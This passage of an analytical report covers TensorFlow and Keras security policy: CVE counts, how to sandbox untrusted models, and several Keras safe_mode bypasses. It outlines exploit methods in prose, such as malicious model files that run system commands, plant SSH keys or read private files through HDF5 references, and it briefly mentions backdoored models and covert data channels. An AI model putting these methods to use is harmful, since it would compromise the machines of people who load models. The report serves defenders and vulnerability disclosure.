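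The single CVE from 2024 is for a bug fixed the year before. According to the security company's own account, *Safety CLI Team Uncovers Unpublished Vulnerability in TensorFlow* (Birney, 2025), the maintainers fixed a crash in the `upper_bound` op on 30 May 2023 and reserved a CVE number, but did not publish the CVE. Safety's analysts noticed the fix in the release notes and contacted the maintainers, and the CVE appeared in July 2024. A company that relied on CVE lists would have had no warning for those 14 months.

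Besides the JSON crash, the 2025 CVEs listed by stack.watch include CVE-2025-55556, which concerns random results when TensorFlow compiles a certain type of layer. Wrong results can matter a great deal, but they are a different problem from an attacker taking over a computer. A February 2026 CVE describes a way for a local user to gain extra privileges through the HDF5 file library. TensorFlow therefore still receives CVEs, but no longer the long lists of them for crashing ops.

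### What the rule change explains

Researchers have continued to find bugs in TensorFlow. *Your Fix Is My Exploit* (2025) presents a fuzzer that found 27 in the latest version, of which developers had already fixed 4 and reproduced another 15. Sixteen of the 27 were also present in version 2.10, so the years of intensive reporting had not eliminated them. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) adds 13 bugs, mostly silent memory errors, across TensorFlow, PyTorch and PaddlePaddle. The researchers reported these 13 as issues in the projects' code repositories, as they would ordinary bugs.

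Fewer reports could explain part of the decline. Baidu's researchers contributed to 86 advisories in 2021 but only 3 in 2022, when the old rule still applied. Because so few teams produce most of the reports, the total can fall sharply when one team finishes a project or moves to another framework.

Some people continued to report bugs similar to those that had received advisories. The bug-bounty platform huntr lists TensorFlow reports with their outcomes, and three of these reports closely resemble earlier advisories.

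| Part of TensorFlow | Earlier advisory | Later report on huntr |
|---|---|---|
| `SplitV` | TFSA-2021-173: crash from negative splits | February 2024: null pointer error, "informative" |
| `max_pool3d` | TFSA-2021-199: crash from a size of zero or less | April 2024: crash from a size that is too large, "informative" |
| `saved_model_cli` | TFSA-2021-167: code injection | March 2023: unsafe loading of user input, "informative" |

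On huntr, the label "informative" appears in place of a reward or a CVE. The platform's list doesn't include reasons, and the bugs in each pair are not identical, so the comparison is weak evidence at best. Two other op crashes, dated 31 March 2023, are labelled "not applicable". If these labels match the maintainers' decisions, the maintainers were already rejecting op crashes under the old policy text, and the rewrite made an existing practice official.

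This would also fit the timing of the advisories, which stopped with a release from March 2023. HiddenLayer quoted the old policy about two months later, so the new wording can hardly have caused the stop. Most plausibly, the maintainers changed how they handled reports, but the unpublished CVE for `upper_bound` also suggests a lapse in paperwork.

PyTorch provides further evidence that advisory counts depend on a project's rules. *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) reports only four published PyTorch vulnerabilities at the time, but it found 98 security-related issues in PyTorch's public bug tracker. According to *SkipFuzz*, PyTorch's developers did not assign CVEs to potential security weaknesses of this kind. The CVE totals therefore don't show that TensorFlow was a hundred times less secure than PyTorch in 2022, or that it became secure in 2024.

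### Code injection in a command-line tool

The `saved_model_cli` case does not fit clearly on either side of the current rule. Users run this tool from the command line to inspect a SavedModel or try it on inputs. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reproduces the advisory for CVE-2021-41228. The tool passed strings from the user to Python's `eval`, which runs a string as code, so an attacker who could influence those strings could run arbitrary code.

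The CVE has a high severity score, 7.5 out of 10. TensorFlow's maintainers considered the impact "not severe" because people always run the tool by hand. An attacker would have to persuade someone to paste in a prepared string, or find a service that passed its customers' text to the tool automatically.

In version 2.7.0 the maintainers added a safe option, on by default. That fix was incomplete, and according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-963* (2026), they removed the call to `eval` in version 2.9.0. They published an advisory each time, although they still thought the impact was limited.

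Under the 2019 rule, this was easy to decide because a tool that reads a list of numbers should not run code hidden in it. The current policy neither recommends nor discourages typing text into a command-line tool. The maintainers accept reports only for scenarios they describe as safe, so the lack of a recommendation probably weakens the reporter's case.

### The case for a narrower rule

In many of the old advisories, the attacker already needed control of the model. CVE-2023-25668, for instance, is an error in `QuantizeAndDequantize`, an op that rounds numbers to a coarser scale. The advisory, as copied in Corgea's *TensorFlow has a heap out-of-buffer read vulnerability in the QuantizeAndDequantize operation*, gives it a severity score of 9.8 and lists a crash or remote code execution as possible results. The error occurs when the op's `axis` setting is larger than the number of dimensions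 in its input. That setting is normally part of the graph, and anyone who can write the graph can also add an op that reads the user's files.

For a company that runs only its own models, a score of 9.8 is therefore misleading. Its patching software would mark the update as urgent, even though an attacker would first have to replace the model. Hundreds of such warnings could also make it easy to miss the few that matter, like the PNG bug.

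In *AIModel-Mutator*, Feng, Chen and colleagues at Baidu (2021) described malicious models as an "open question" for a threat model. Their tool altered the graphs of Keras models saved in TensorFlow's format, generated models for 66 known TensorFlow CVEs and found six new vulnerabilities. They argued that a malicious developer could make even trivial bugs dangerous, because the victim could trigger the attack with normal inputs. A model can reach these bugs, but the same developer could get the victim's files without any bug, as the TensorAbuse attacks later confirmed.

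There is also little sign that criminals have exploited TensorFlow's bugs. Radical Notion's *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* counts 432 TensorFlow CVEs since 2019. None is in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. This is weak evidence of safety, because the catalogue includes only cases that someone has detected and confirmed. The same page counts 260 CVEs with public exploits, but these may include the few lines of code in many TensorFlow advisories that crash an op.

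A narrower rule also helps users understand the risk of untrusted graphs. Even a fully patched TensorFlow will run a graph that reads private files and sends them elsewhere. When a project publishes a patch for a bug triggered by a crafted graph, users may infer that untrusted graphs are safe once they have installed it.

### The case against it

The strictest part of the rule is the standard of proof. A fuzzer usually produces a crash, and turning that crash into a working exploit can take much longer and require different skills. Some memory errors look harmless until an expert finds a way to exploit them. A project that waits for a working exploit may leave such an error unfixed for longer, and attackers may develop one in the meantime without disclosing it.

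A bug in `EditDistance` is a good example of what could be missed. This op counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another, for example to compare a transcript with the correct text. *IvySyn* (2022) reports that the op's kernel used numbers from its input to calculate where to write each result, but did not check whether the position was negative. An attacker who controlled the input could therefore write to memory near the output and might take over the process. *IvySyn* reports a critical severity rating, and TensorFlow's developers added the missing check.

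The dangerous numbers in `EditDistance` are input data rather than fixed settings in the graph, so a service that let users submit their own reference transcripts might pass such numbers to the op. Under the current rule, a researcher who found this bug would have to find and exploit a benign production model that passes users' data to the op. If none of Alphabet's published models did so, the researcher could not meet the reporting form's request, even if other companies' private models were vulnerable.

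No one has published a count of the old advisories whose bugs a user could trigger through data alone. Of the 390 titles from 2021 to 2023, only four name code that decodes PNG, GIF or raw data, which supports the maintainers' view that most of the bugs were unlikely to affect real users. But you can't tell from a title whether an ordinary model passes user data to an op, and `EditDistance` would not be among the four.

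Not treating bugs as vulnerabilities would do less harm if the maintainers fixed them promptly, but the limited evidence suggests they may not. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) reports that none of its six confirmed TensorFlow bugs had been fixed, compared with 53 of its 87 confirmed PyTorch bugs. One of the six could crash a program and received CVE-2025-55559. Six bugs are too few for a firm comparison, and Google's declining investment in TensorFlow could explain the delay just as well as the policy.

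The narrower rule also weakens a possible defence. In 2019 the maintainers noted that users could in theory permit only a few safe ops in untrusted graphs. Anyone who tried this could expect the project to treat memory errors in those ops as vulnerabilities. Now a graph with only arithmetic ops, and none that access files, might still run an attacker's machine code through a known bug, and the maintainers would not regard it as a security issue unless benign models exposed it too.

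The maintainers have good reasons for excluding harm that requires a malicious graph, and for no longer publishing a severe-sounding advisory for every impossible argument. Their demand for an exploit against an Alphabet model is harder to defend. A project could instead accept any memory error that a user's data can plausibly reach, and separately label bugs that require a malicious graph. Companies that run only their own models could then ignore those bugs, while anyone filtering or isolating other people's models would still learn which ops had memory errors.

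## What the advice to sandbox requires

TensorFlow's maintainers don't promise to contain a malicious model, so anyone who has to run an untrusted one needs protection from outside TensorFlow. The current policy covers this in one sentence: "If you need to run untrusted models, execute them inside a sandbox."

The 2019 version was firmer and more practical. TensorFlow's maintainers told users to "always" sandbox untrusted models, named nsjail as an example and warned that TensorFlow itself is not a sandbox. They also recommended running `ModelServer` in a sandbox, under a separate account with reduced permissions, and authenticating requests from untrusted networks. None of this detail remains, and the word "sandbox" now links to Google's general pages on sandboxing code. The current text adds a reason for the advice, at least where users share models, which is that the maintainers know of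 no good way to detect malicious ones.

The overview of those general pages, Google's *Sandboxing Code*, lists eight tools with a sentence or two on each. Its examples of risky code are a document parser, a browser's HTML engine and a JavaScript engine, not a machine-learning model. It describes the decision whether a risk justifies the effort of sandboxing as the hardest part. For untrusted models, TensorFlow's maintainers have already made that decision, but they leave the user to work out:

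- which files the model may read and write
- whether it may use the network
- how much memory, processor time and disk space it may use
- which passwords and access keys are within its reach
- whether it may use a graphics processor (GPU)
- what other programs may do with its output
- how to tell whether the isolation is good enough

Choosing a tool doesn't answer these questions. With Sandbox2, one of the eight, a developer writes a policy that specifies which requests a program may make to the operating system and which files it can see. According to Google's *Sandbox2 Explained*, a very tight policy could allow a program only to read its input and write its output. An attacker who took over the program could then do nothing worse than produce bad output. TensorFlow needs more permissions than this because it has to load libraries, allocate memory and start threads. The user has to find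 out which ones it needs, and may grant too many to get it to run.

### Four kinds of isolation

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system and is unrelated to the kernels that carry out TensorFlow's ops. A program makes a system call to request that the Linux kernel open a file or contact another computer. Sandboxes differ mainly in how they handle these calls.

Nsjail and Sandbox2 run a program as a restricted process, with a filter on its system calls and a limited view of the machine's files and network. The filter has to suit the program, and gVisor's developers point out that a filter loose enough to run most programs exposes most of the Linux kernel.

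A container packages a program with its own files and libraries, and uses similar Linux features to separate it from the rest of the machine. Containers are convenient for TensorFlow because the package can include the right versions of all the software it needs. However, Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* says ordinary containers provide only "a degree of isolation", since they can still make most system calls to the host's Linux kernel. Unless the user sets limits, a container can also use as much memory and processor time as the host allows, according to Docker's *Resource constraints*.

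gVisor puts a substitute for the Linux kernel between the program and the real one. This substitute runs as an ordinary program and answers system calls itself, making a small set of its own calls to the host when necessary. To break out, an attacker would need to defeat both layers. But gVisor's *Security Model* makes clear that a sandboxed program can still read and write the files the user has given it and make network connections. A user who gives the sandbox access to a home folder and the internet has therefore left a malicious model free to steal files.

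A virtual machine runs a complete second operating system, with its own Linux kernel, on simulated or partly simulated hardware. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation but warn that their security depends on what the host exposes to them. Virtual machines also start more slowly and use more resources. On Google Cloud, each small virtual machine takes one to two seconds to start and adds an overhead of a quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory. A gVisor sandbox starts in under 0.2 seconds.

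Many models need a GPU or one of Google's TPUs (processors designed for machine learning), and this weakens or complicates every kind of isolation.

| Kind of isolation | What it shares with the host | Effect of adding a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The Linux kernel, through permitted system calls | The filter must also permit calls to the GPU driver |
| Container | The Linux kernel, through most system calls | The model uses the host's GPU driver |
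| gVisor | The Linux kernel, indirectly | The host's driver still does the work, so some driver bugs remain a risk |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the software that manages virtual machines | Often unsupported; otherwise the virtual machine may need a whole GPU |

Programs send instructions to a GPU driver mostly through the `ioctl` system call, which can do very different things depending on its arguments. gVisor's developers give it as an example of a call so broad that writing a secure filter for it may be impossible. Google Cloud supports some GPUs and TPUs in gVisor, but warns that gVisor does not protect against every flaw in their drivers.

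Google Cloud's small virtual machines don't support GPUs or TPUs. Docker can hand a physical NVIDIA GPU over to a virtual machine, which then runs its own driver. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* labels this feature experimental and limits it to GPUs that nothing else is using, which rules out a laptop whose only GPU also runs the screen.

Checking that a sandbox is running is easier than checking that it is adequate. Inside gVisor, for instance, the command for reading the Linux kernel's log returns joke messages such as "Digging up root...", because gVisor makes up the log. Seeing these messages confirms that gVisor is handling the system calls, but not that the user has kept the right files out of the sandbox.

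gVisor's developers accept responsibility for the sandbox boundary. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* ranks flaws that let code run on the host as the most severe. If a malicious graph escaped through such a flaw, it would be a vulnerability in gVisor, not in TensorFlow.

Google recently made isolation easier for some of its cloud customers. In July 2026, *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026) introduced ready-made sandboxes for untrusted code. Pei and Block wrote that developers had previously needed to build "complex sandboxing infrastructure". They were promoting a product, but their description fits the list of decisions above.

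### Testing a stranger's image classifier

Suppose someone downloads an image classifier from a stranger and wants to measure its accuracy on 10,000 private photographs whose correct categories are already known. The classifier is a SavedModel that assigns each 224 × 224-pixel image to one of 1,000 categories.

The tester first uses trusted software outside the sandbox to decode each photograph, shrink it and store only its colour values. At one byte per value, a photograph takes up 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 bytes, and the full set about 1.5 GB. The model never receives the original files, which may record the place and time of each picture. The correct categories stay outside the sandbox too, because a model that could read them could copy them and get a perfect score.

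| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | TensorFlow, the model and the prepared images, all read-only | The model can't read documents or saved passwords |
| Writing files | One temporary folder, deleted afterwards | Another program can't later run a file the model left behind |
| Network | None | The model can't send the photographs to anyone |
| Memory | A fixed limit, such as 8 GB | A graph can ask for more memory than the machine has |
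| Time | 30 minutes | A graph can loop forever |
| Credentials | None, and a separate user account | A stolen access key could remain useful long after the test |
| Output | 10,000 whole numbers from 0 to 999 | A short program can check every value |

The tester should run this model without a GPU. If it takes 50 milliseconds per photograph on an ordinary processor, the whole test takes a little over eight minutes. The sandbox then doesn't have to expose a GPU driver, so the tester can use gVisor or a virtual machine. If a graph exploits a memory error in TensorFlow, either is safer than a restricted process because the attacker's code still wouldn't have direct access to the host's Linux kernel.

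NsJail's defaults match several of these choices. According to a 2022 copy of its documentation, NsJail cuts the program off from the outside network, clears its environment variables (settings that often include access keys) and makes its main directory read-only. It also stops the program after 600 seconds and limits each file to 1 MB.

But some of the defaults would stop a harmless model. Besides limiting elapsed time, nsjail limits total processor time across all cores to 600 seconds. A classifier that kept eight cores busy would reach that limit after 75 seconds and, at the speed assumed above, would have processed only 1,500 photographs. The tester could time a trusted model of similar size and raise both limits accordingly, which is safer than turning them off.

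File access is easier to get wrong. Nsjail's documentation suggests using the machine's root directory if the user has not prepared a separate set of files for the sandbox. The host's files are then protected from changes but visible inside the sandbox. gVisor's command for quick tests also lets the program read all of the host's files by default, but gVisor's developers recommend a different setup for security testing.

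A rented cloud machine usually has a metadata service, from which programs can get information about the machine and often temporary access keys. Google Cloud recommends blocking sandboxed programs from reaching it. In this test, removing all network access should also block it, but the tester should check, because some sandboxes have separate network settings.

The tester has to load the model inside the sandbox too, since loading a SavedModel runs ops. A small program outside the sandbox then reads the results and rejects anything other than 10,000 numbers in the right range. The tester shouldn't open a chart, web page or Python pickle file that came out of the sandbox, because a malicious file could exploit the program that opens it.

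Even a list of valid numbers can carry hidden information. Choosing one of 1,000 categories can encode log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, so 10,000 answers can encode up to about 99,700 bits, or 12 kilobytes, enough for roughly 2,000 words of text. A malicious model could use some of its answers to describe the contents of the photographs, but its author would have to see those answers to learn anything. If the tester publishes only the number of correct answers, that number has 10,001 possible values and can carry less than 14 bits.

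The sandbox can't keep the photographs from the model, which needs them as input, and it can't ensure that the model's answers are correct. A model with a backdoor, a form of sabotage, could classify all 10,000 photographs correctly and still give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a particular mark.

A clean test is also weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere. A graph can contain a branch that reads private files only when it receives a certain image, and the 10,000 photographs may not include that image. If a colleague then copies the model to a laptop and loads it outside the sandbox, the branch runs with all the colleague's permissions. A company that adopts the model therefore needs to run it in a sandbox every time.

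### When several customers share a server

A sandbox around an entire server protects the host from the models, but it does not protect the models from each other. All the graphs that `ModelServer` runs in parallel have the server's permissions, so one customer's graph can use a file-reading op to read any other customer's model or data that the server can read.

TensorFlow's maintainers leave isolation to the operator. They recommend separating the models' networks as well as their data, partly so that one customer can't send a graph to run under another's identity. If customers can use each other's models, the maintainers want the operator to warn them that this effectively means running other customers' code.

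The obvious solution is to give each customer a separate sandbox, as gVisor's developers recommend. This is less efficient than running all the models in one process. With Google Cloud's small virtual machines, 100 customers would need 25 processor cores and about 13 GB of memory for overhead alone. gVisor's overhead varies with use and starts lower, so an operator with many small, rarely used models might prefer gVisor.

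Programs in separate sandboxes can still be exposed to each other if they share a GPU. Google Cloud tells customers not to let sandboxed programs take turns on one, because the GPU does not fully isolate them. TensorFlow's maintainers similarly warn that a model might learn about another's data from side effects such as timing, or leave malicious code running on the GPU. They ask people to report such flaws to the hardware's manufacturer. An operator whose customers don't trust each other may therefore need to give each customer a whole GPU, which can cost far more than the sandbox.

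One customer can also use up the resources that everyone shares. TensorFlow's maintainers suggest limits on requests, access controls and monitors that restart a broken server. A monitor shortens an outage, but the server may fail again if the customer repeats the request that caused it. Memory and processor limits for each sandbox, which Google Cloud recommends, would confine most of the damage to the customer who caused it.

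### How Chrome's developers specify isolation

Google's browser team gives its engineers much more specific instructions. Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome, and its *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* covers any large model that a browser feature uses. The two main goals are to prevent arbitrary code execution and to prevent one website from obtaining a user's information from another.

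Chromium's "rule of 2" also applies to models. It allows code to combine at most two of three risky properties: untrustworthy input, a memory-unsafe language, and high privileges. The software that runs models is usually written in a memory-unsafe language, so a model that processes data from a website has to run with low privileges.

Engineers have to decode complex data, which includes images, audio and video, in a sandboxed process. They can put the whole model in the sandbox, or decode the data in one sandbox and send it to the model in a simpler format. The rule doesn't apply to a model that only splits text into tokens (short pieces) before making its prediction.

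This is stricter than TensorFlow's policy, which treats untrusted PNG, BMP and GIF images as safe to process without a sandbox. A browser may handle images from millions of websites, so its developers have good reason to assume that some will be malicious and that even a well-tested decoder may have bugs.

Chromium's rule for output is also stricter. If attackers can control any part of a model's input, engineers must assume that the attackers control all of its output. The output then has to be a simple type, such as a list of numbers, or go to another sandboxed process for decoding. Chromium also recommends limiting the output's size, checking the size and format of the input, and disabling custom ops that might decode complex data.

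Under the guidelines, engineers may treat a model that Google delivers as being as safe as the rest of Chrome's code if Chrome's update system can verify where it came from. They then decide where to run it based on what it does and the data it receives. Someone with a stranger's SavedModel can't use this rule, because verifying the file's origin wouldn't show that the stranger is trustworthy.

Chromium's guidance for websites that supply their own models is closer to that situation. Under that guidance, a trusted process should control which operations an untrusted model can reach, a restriction similar to the short list of safe ops that TensorFlow's maintainers considered in 2019. This is practical for Chrome's developers because they design the interface websites use and can leave out operations such as reading files. Someone who loads a SavedModel in ordinary TensorFlow gets the full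 set of ops and has to impose any limits from outside.

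## The dispute over Keras models and safe mode

Keras's developers tried to build a limit into the loading function itself. The `safe_mode` option, which is on by default, blocks models that carry one kind of Python code. Google's security team, the Keras team and outside organisations have since disagreed about whether a way to bypass this option is a vulnerability.

### Lambda layers and what safe mode refuses

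Most Keras models consist of standard layers. In a .keras archive, a text file called `config.json` lists the class and settings of each layer. To load the model, Keras looks up each class in the user's own installation and rebuilds the layers. The archive of a model with only standard layers holds names, settings and numbers but no code.

A developer who needs a step that no standard layer provides can write a short Python function and wrap it in a Lambda layer. The y = 5x model could look like this:

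```python
model = keras.Sequential([
    keras.Input(shape=(1,)),
    keras.layers.Lambda(lambda x: 5 * x),
])
model.save("times_five.keras")
```

The function `lambda x: 5 * x` has no name that another computer could look up, so Keras saves its bytecode, the compiled instructions that the Python interpreter runs. When someone loads the model, Keras turns the bytecode back into a function. According to a 2025 study of model loading by Digregorio and colleagues, the code runs at this point, before the user asks for a prediction.

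Multiplying by five is harmless, but a Lambda layer's function could contain any Python code, including code that deletes files. This makes the layer a program in the ordinary sense, unlike a SavedModel's graph, which can use only the installed ops.

Safe mode makes Keras stop with an error when a model it is loading contains a Lambda layer's bytecode. Keras 2.13 introduced it in 2023, although TensorFlow's *tf.keras.saving.load_model* already lists the option for version 2.12. The error message, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), warns of arbitrary code execution and says users can pass `safe_mode=False` if they trust the model's source. Safe mode doesn't examine what the function does, so it also rejects the harmless model above, and anyone who needs a legitimate model with a Lambda layer has to turn it off.

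TensorFlow documents a narrower protection than the name "safe mode" implies. It describes the option as "whether to disallow unsafe lambda deserialization", where deserialization means rebuilding objects from a file. According to the documentation, the option applies only to the .keras format, so it doesn't cover older HDF5 (.h5) files. TensorFlow also warns that loading with safe mode off can trigger arbitrary code execution. It doesn't guarantee that loading with safe mode on is free of this risk, but many readers will probably infer that it is.

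### CVE-2024-3660 and Google's objection

The first dispute was about versions of Keras that had no safe mode. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps researchers and software makers handle newly found vulnerabilities. On 10 January 2024, it notified Google that Keras before version 2.13 would load a Lambda layer and run any code in it. An attacker could add such a layer to a popular model and redistribute the model.

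Google did not dispute the behaviour. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), Google pointed to TensorFlow's security policy and considered the issue "sufficiently covered in documentation", and therefore not a vulnerability. CERT/CC published its note, VU#253266, on 16 April 2024 anyway, with the number CVE-2024-3660, because it wanted to make the issue "actionable for users to update Keras" and worried that many newer developers did not know what the policy implied. The note still lists Google as "Not Affected".

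Google's position follows from the policy. If a model is a program, a model that runs code is working as designed, in both Keras 2.12 and 2.13. But 2.12 was riskier, because only 2.13 refused Lambda layers by default. The policy gave companies no reason to upgrade, whereas a CVE would make their patching software flag 2.12.

Safe mode was already available by the time of the dispute, because version 2.13 came out before CERT/CC contacted Google. *Is TensorFlow Keras "Safe Mode" Actually Safe?* (2025), by JFrog, a company that sells software security tools, nevertheless describes safe mode as the response to CVE-2024-3660. People learned from the CVE about an improvement that they could already install.

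Digregorio and colleagues found one earlier CVE for loading a Keras model, CVE-2021-37678, issued when TensorFlow's maintainers still used their broader rule. It concerned models described in YAML, a text format whose use the developers later deprecated.

According to CERT/CC's note, safe mode did not check models in the older formats, including HDF5, even in Keras 2.13 and above. Upgrading therefore did not protect someone who loaded a malicious .h5 file, and the note advised people to use the new format as well as the new version.

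A smaller case followed in July 2024, involving TensorFlow Probability, a library for models that work with probability distributions. Its variant of the Lambda layer, DistributionLambda, stores a function as a Python pickle. HiddenLayer's *Deserialization of untrusted data leading to arbitrary code execution* (2024) shows that a saved .h5 model can be altered to run an attacker's code when loaded. It rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10 and lists every version from 0.7 on as affected. In the demonstration, the victim had the library installed and told Keras to expect this kind of layer, so the attack threatens fewer people than an ordinary Lambda layer does. The advisory lists neither a CVE number nor a fixed version, so it gives users less to act on than CERT/CC did.

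### Four ways around safe mode in 2025

No CVE concerned safe mode itself until 2025, when research by Digregorio and colleagues and by JFrog led to four. Google assigned their severity scores.

| CVE | How the model file got around safe mode | Score | Fixed in Keras |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | It named a Python function already on the victim's computer | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-8747 | It used Keras's own function for downloading files | 8.6 | 3.11.0 |
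| CVE-2025-9906 | It used another Keras function to turn safe mode off | 8.6 | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9905 | It used the old HDF5 format, which safe mode ignored | 7.3 | 3.11.3 |

The attack behind CVE-2025-1550 exploited Keras's normal process for loading a model. Keras reads the name of a class or function from `config.json`, imports it and uses it to rebuild the layer. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras hardly checked what the name referred to. An attacker could therefore name a standard Python function for running system commands and supply its arguments through the connections between layers. Safe mode missed the attack because it searched for bytecode inside the file, and this file had none.

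JFrog noted that this method is limited because Keras always passes the function a tensor as its first argument. The attacker therefore needs a function that accepts a tensor and still does something useful for the attack. Python's standard library had at least one.

Keras 3.9, released in early March 2025, accepted only functions from Keras and three related packages. About a week later, JFrog published a way around the new check. Keras includes a function for downloading a file to a chosen folder, so a model could use it to put the attacker's login key where the computer keeps its list of accepted keys. CVE-2025-8747, which covers this method, did not appear until August. Digregorio and colleagues had independently reported a similar attack.

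They also found a more direct way to bypass safe mode. Keras keeps the safe mode setting in memory while it loads a model, and one of its internal functions can change that setting. A model could call this function to turn safe mode off and then load its malicious part, even if the user had explicitly asked for safe mode. Google assigned CVE-2025-9906 to this vulnerability.

In version 3.11.0, the Keras team stopped relying on the package name alone. An object named in a model file now has to belong to a class meant to be saved, and the team blocked several internal functions outright. Corgea's *Keras is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* adds that Keras now applies safe mode before it reads any settings from the file.

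The severity scores are less precise than they look. *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists 7.3 under the newest version of the scoring system and 9.8 under an older one. OSV has two entries for CVE-2025-8747, one with a score of 8.8 and the other, *CVE-2025-8747* (2025), with 7.8. Those two assessments differ only in whether a malicious file that the victim downloads and opens counts as a network attack or a local one.

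HiddenLayer reported a fifth flaw, CVE-2025-49655. Keras can wrap a layer written in PyTorch, and in versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 it loaded the wrapped layer as an unrestricted pickle even in safe mode. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 9.8. HiddenLayer sent its report on 30 July 2025, following Keras's reporting instructions. The Keras team acknowledged it two days later, published a fix on 13 August and agreed to a CVE on 25 August, and nobody in that timeline argued that a malicious model is simply a program.

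### Google's two answers to CVE-2025-9905

The simplest of the 2025 bypasses caused the most disagreement. An attacker only had to save a model containing a malicious Lambda layer as an .h5 file. If the victim loaded it with `safe_mode=True`, Keras accepted the setting but never passed it to the routine that loads this older format, so the code ran without any warning.

Digregorio and colleagues reported this to Google's open-source security team, which had handled their earlier Keras reports. The team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". In the discussion that followed, its members wrote that they "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" because they didn't consider it reliable enough. They had changed their minds while handling the report that led to CVE-2025-9906. They suggested that `safe_mode` might be a poor name, and added that they did not speak for the Keras team,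 which might disagree.

The reporter emailed the address in Keras's security policy, received no answer, and then filed a private report on GitHub, according to OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025). He asked only for an error message when someone used safe mode with a file in the older HDF5 format. The Keras team went further and extended safe mode to HDF5 files in version 3.11.3, including the restrictions added for CVE-2025-9906.

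Google, which has authority to assign CVEs for its own software, then assigned one to the issue. NVD's *CVE-2025-9905 Detail* lists Google as the source of both the record and its score of 7.3, which is rated high severity. Google's security team had previously declined to fix the flaw.

The security team was objecting to the broader promise of a safe mode. In a related exchange, its members told Digregorio and colleagues that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible", since models are code. "Infeasible" is an odd label for this particular flaw, which the Keras team fixed by passing on an option and applying existing checks, but the security team could accept that it was easy to fix and still expect researchers to find another.

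The two teams were therefore partly answering different questions. If safe mode were a security boundary, Google would have to treat every way around it as a vulnerability. Hardening means adding a check that stops the easiest attacks without promising to stop the rest. As hardening, safe mode is useful even if it sometimes fails, and extending it to .h5 files was an improvement. Google's security team had good reason not to guarantee safe mode, because the first fix had failed within about a week.

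The name "safe mode" makes this compromise hard to maintain. The documentation said that safe mode applied only to the new format, so Google could have answered, as it did in 2024, that the documentation covered the issue. To test this defence, the reporter asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect when loading an .h5 file with safe mode on. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. He acknowledged that this was anecdotal, but a survey by Digregorio and colleagues also found that safe mode made people much more comfortable about loading a shared model.

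A user who passes `safe_mode=True` is asking for protection. According to TensorFlow's policy, a framework can't provide it, but the user may never have seen the policy, whereas the option appears in the code that loads the model. A more literal name would reduce this conflict. For example, JFrog proposed an extra option called `block_all_lambda`, which describes what Keras would do without implying that the result is safe.

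### More flaws in 2026

Researchers kept finding vulnerabilities in Keras after the exchange with Google. Excluding duplicates, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists one advisory for 2024, seven for 2025 and 11 for 2026 up to late November. TensorFlow's own CVEs had almost stopped by then. Nine of the 11 advisories from 2026 concern loading a model, its weights or its settings, and all nine require the victim to process something from the attacker. TensorFlow's maintainers would exclude such reports under their current policy, so the difference in numbers is weak evidence of which project has the safer code.

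One of these flaws, CVE-2026-1462, involved `TFSMLayer`, a Keras layer that loads a SavedModel and uses it like any other layer. A .keras file could name a SavedModel at a location chosen by the attacker, and Keras would load it even in safe mode. The attacker's graph then ran when the user asked for a prediction. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2547* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 and lists version 3.13.2 as the fix.

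Safe mode now blocks this layer. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.layers.TFSMLayer* explains that external SavedModels "may contain attacker-controlled executable graph code", which is very close to the policy's claim. TensorFlow's maintainers use that claim to explain why they don't protect people from malicious graphs, while the Keras team uses it as a reason to block them.

CVE-2026-12481, a flaw published in July 2026, arose because Keras treated safe mode as off when it was not set. If a program rebuilt a single layer or copied a model without setting safe mode, Keras accepted a Lambda layer's bytecode. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) scores the flaw at 8.8 and lists fixes in versions 3.12.3 and 3.15.0. According to Corgea, version 3.15.0 treats anything except an explicit "off" as "on".

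A year after HiddenLayer reported the weakness, the wrapper for PyTorch layers had it too. This flaw is listed as CVE-2026-12484, with a score of 7.8. Users may struggle to tell whether they have the fix, because OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) calls version 3.15.0 vulnerable in its description but gives it as the fixed version in its list of versions.

Other advisories concern the weights, which safe mode does not cover. As with TensorFlow's checkpoints, a file that supposedly holds only numbers could make the software do something other than load them. Keras usually stores weights in HDF5, a format that lets one file refer to data in another. A malicious weights file could point to a private file on the victim's disk, and Keras would read the private file's contents into the model as if they were weights. The attacker would still need to get the data back, for instance from a retrained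 copy of the model that the victim published. GitLab also lists a later flaw that let attackers use a different HDF5 feature to get past an incomplete fix for this problem.

Google's security team looks right about safe mode's reliability. GitLab's list for 2025 and 2026 includes at least seven flaws, in quite different parts of Keras, that were exploitable with safe mode on. The same list supports the Keras team's decision to keep repairing safe mode. The plain Lambda attack now fails by default in both file formats, so an attacker has to find a new flaw or a victim with an old version.

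### Who decides whether there is a CVE

Whether a Keras flaw received a CVE has depended a good deal on who handled the report.

| Flaw | First response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No check on Lambda layers before 2.13 | Google: covered by documentation | CERT/CC published a CVE |
| Unsafe loading of weights from .npz files | huntr apparently rejected the report | Keras fixed it 11 months later, with no CVE |
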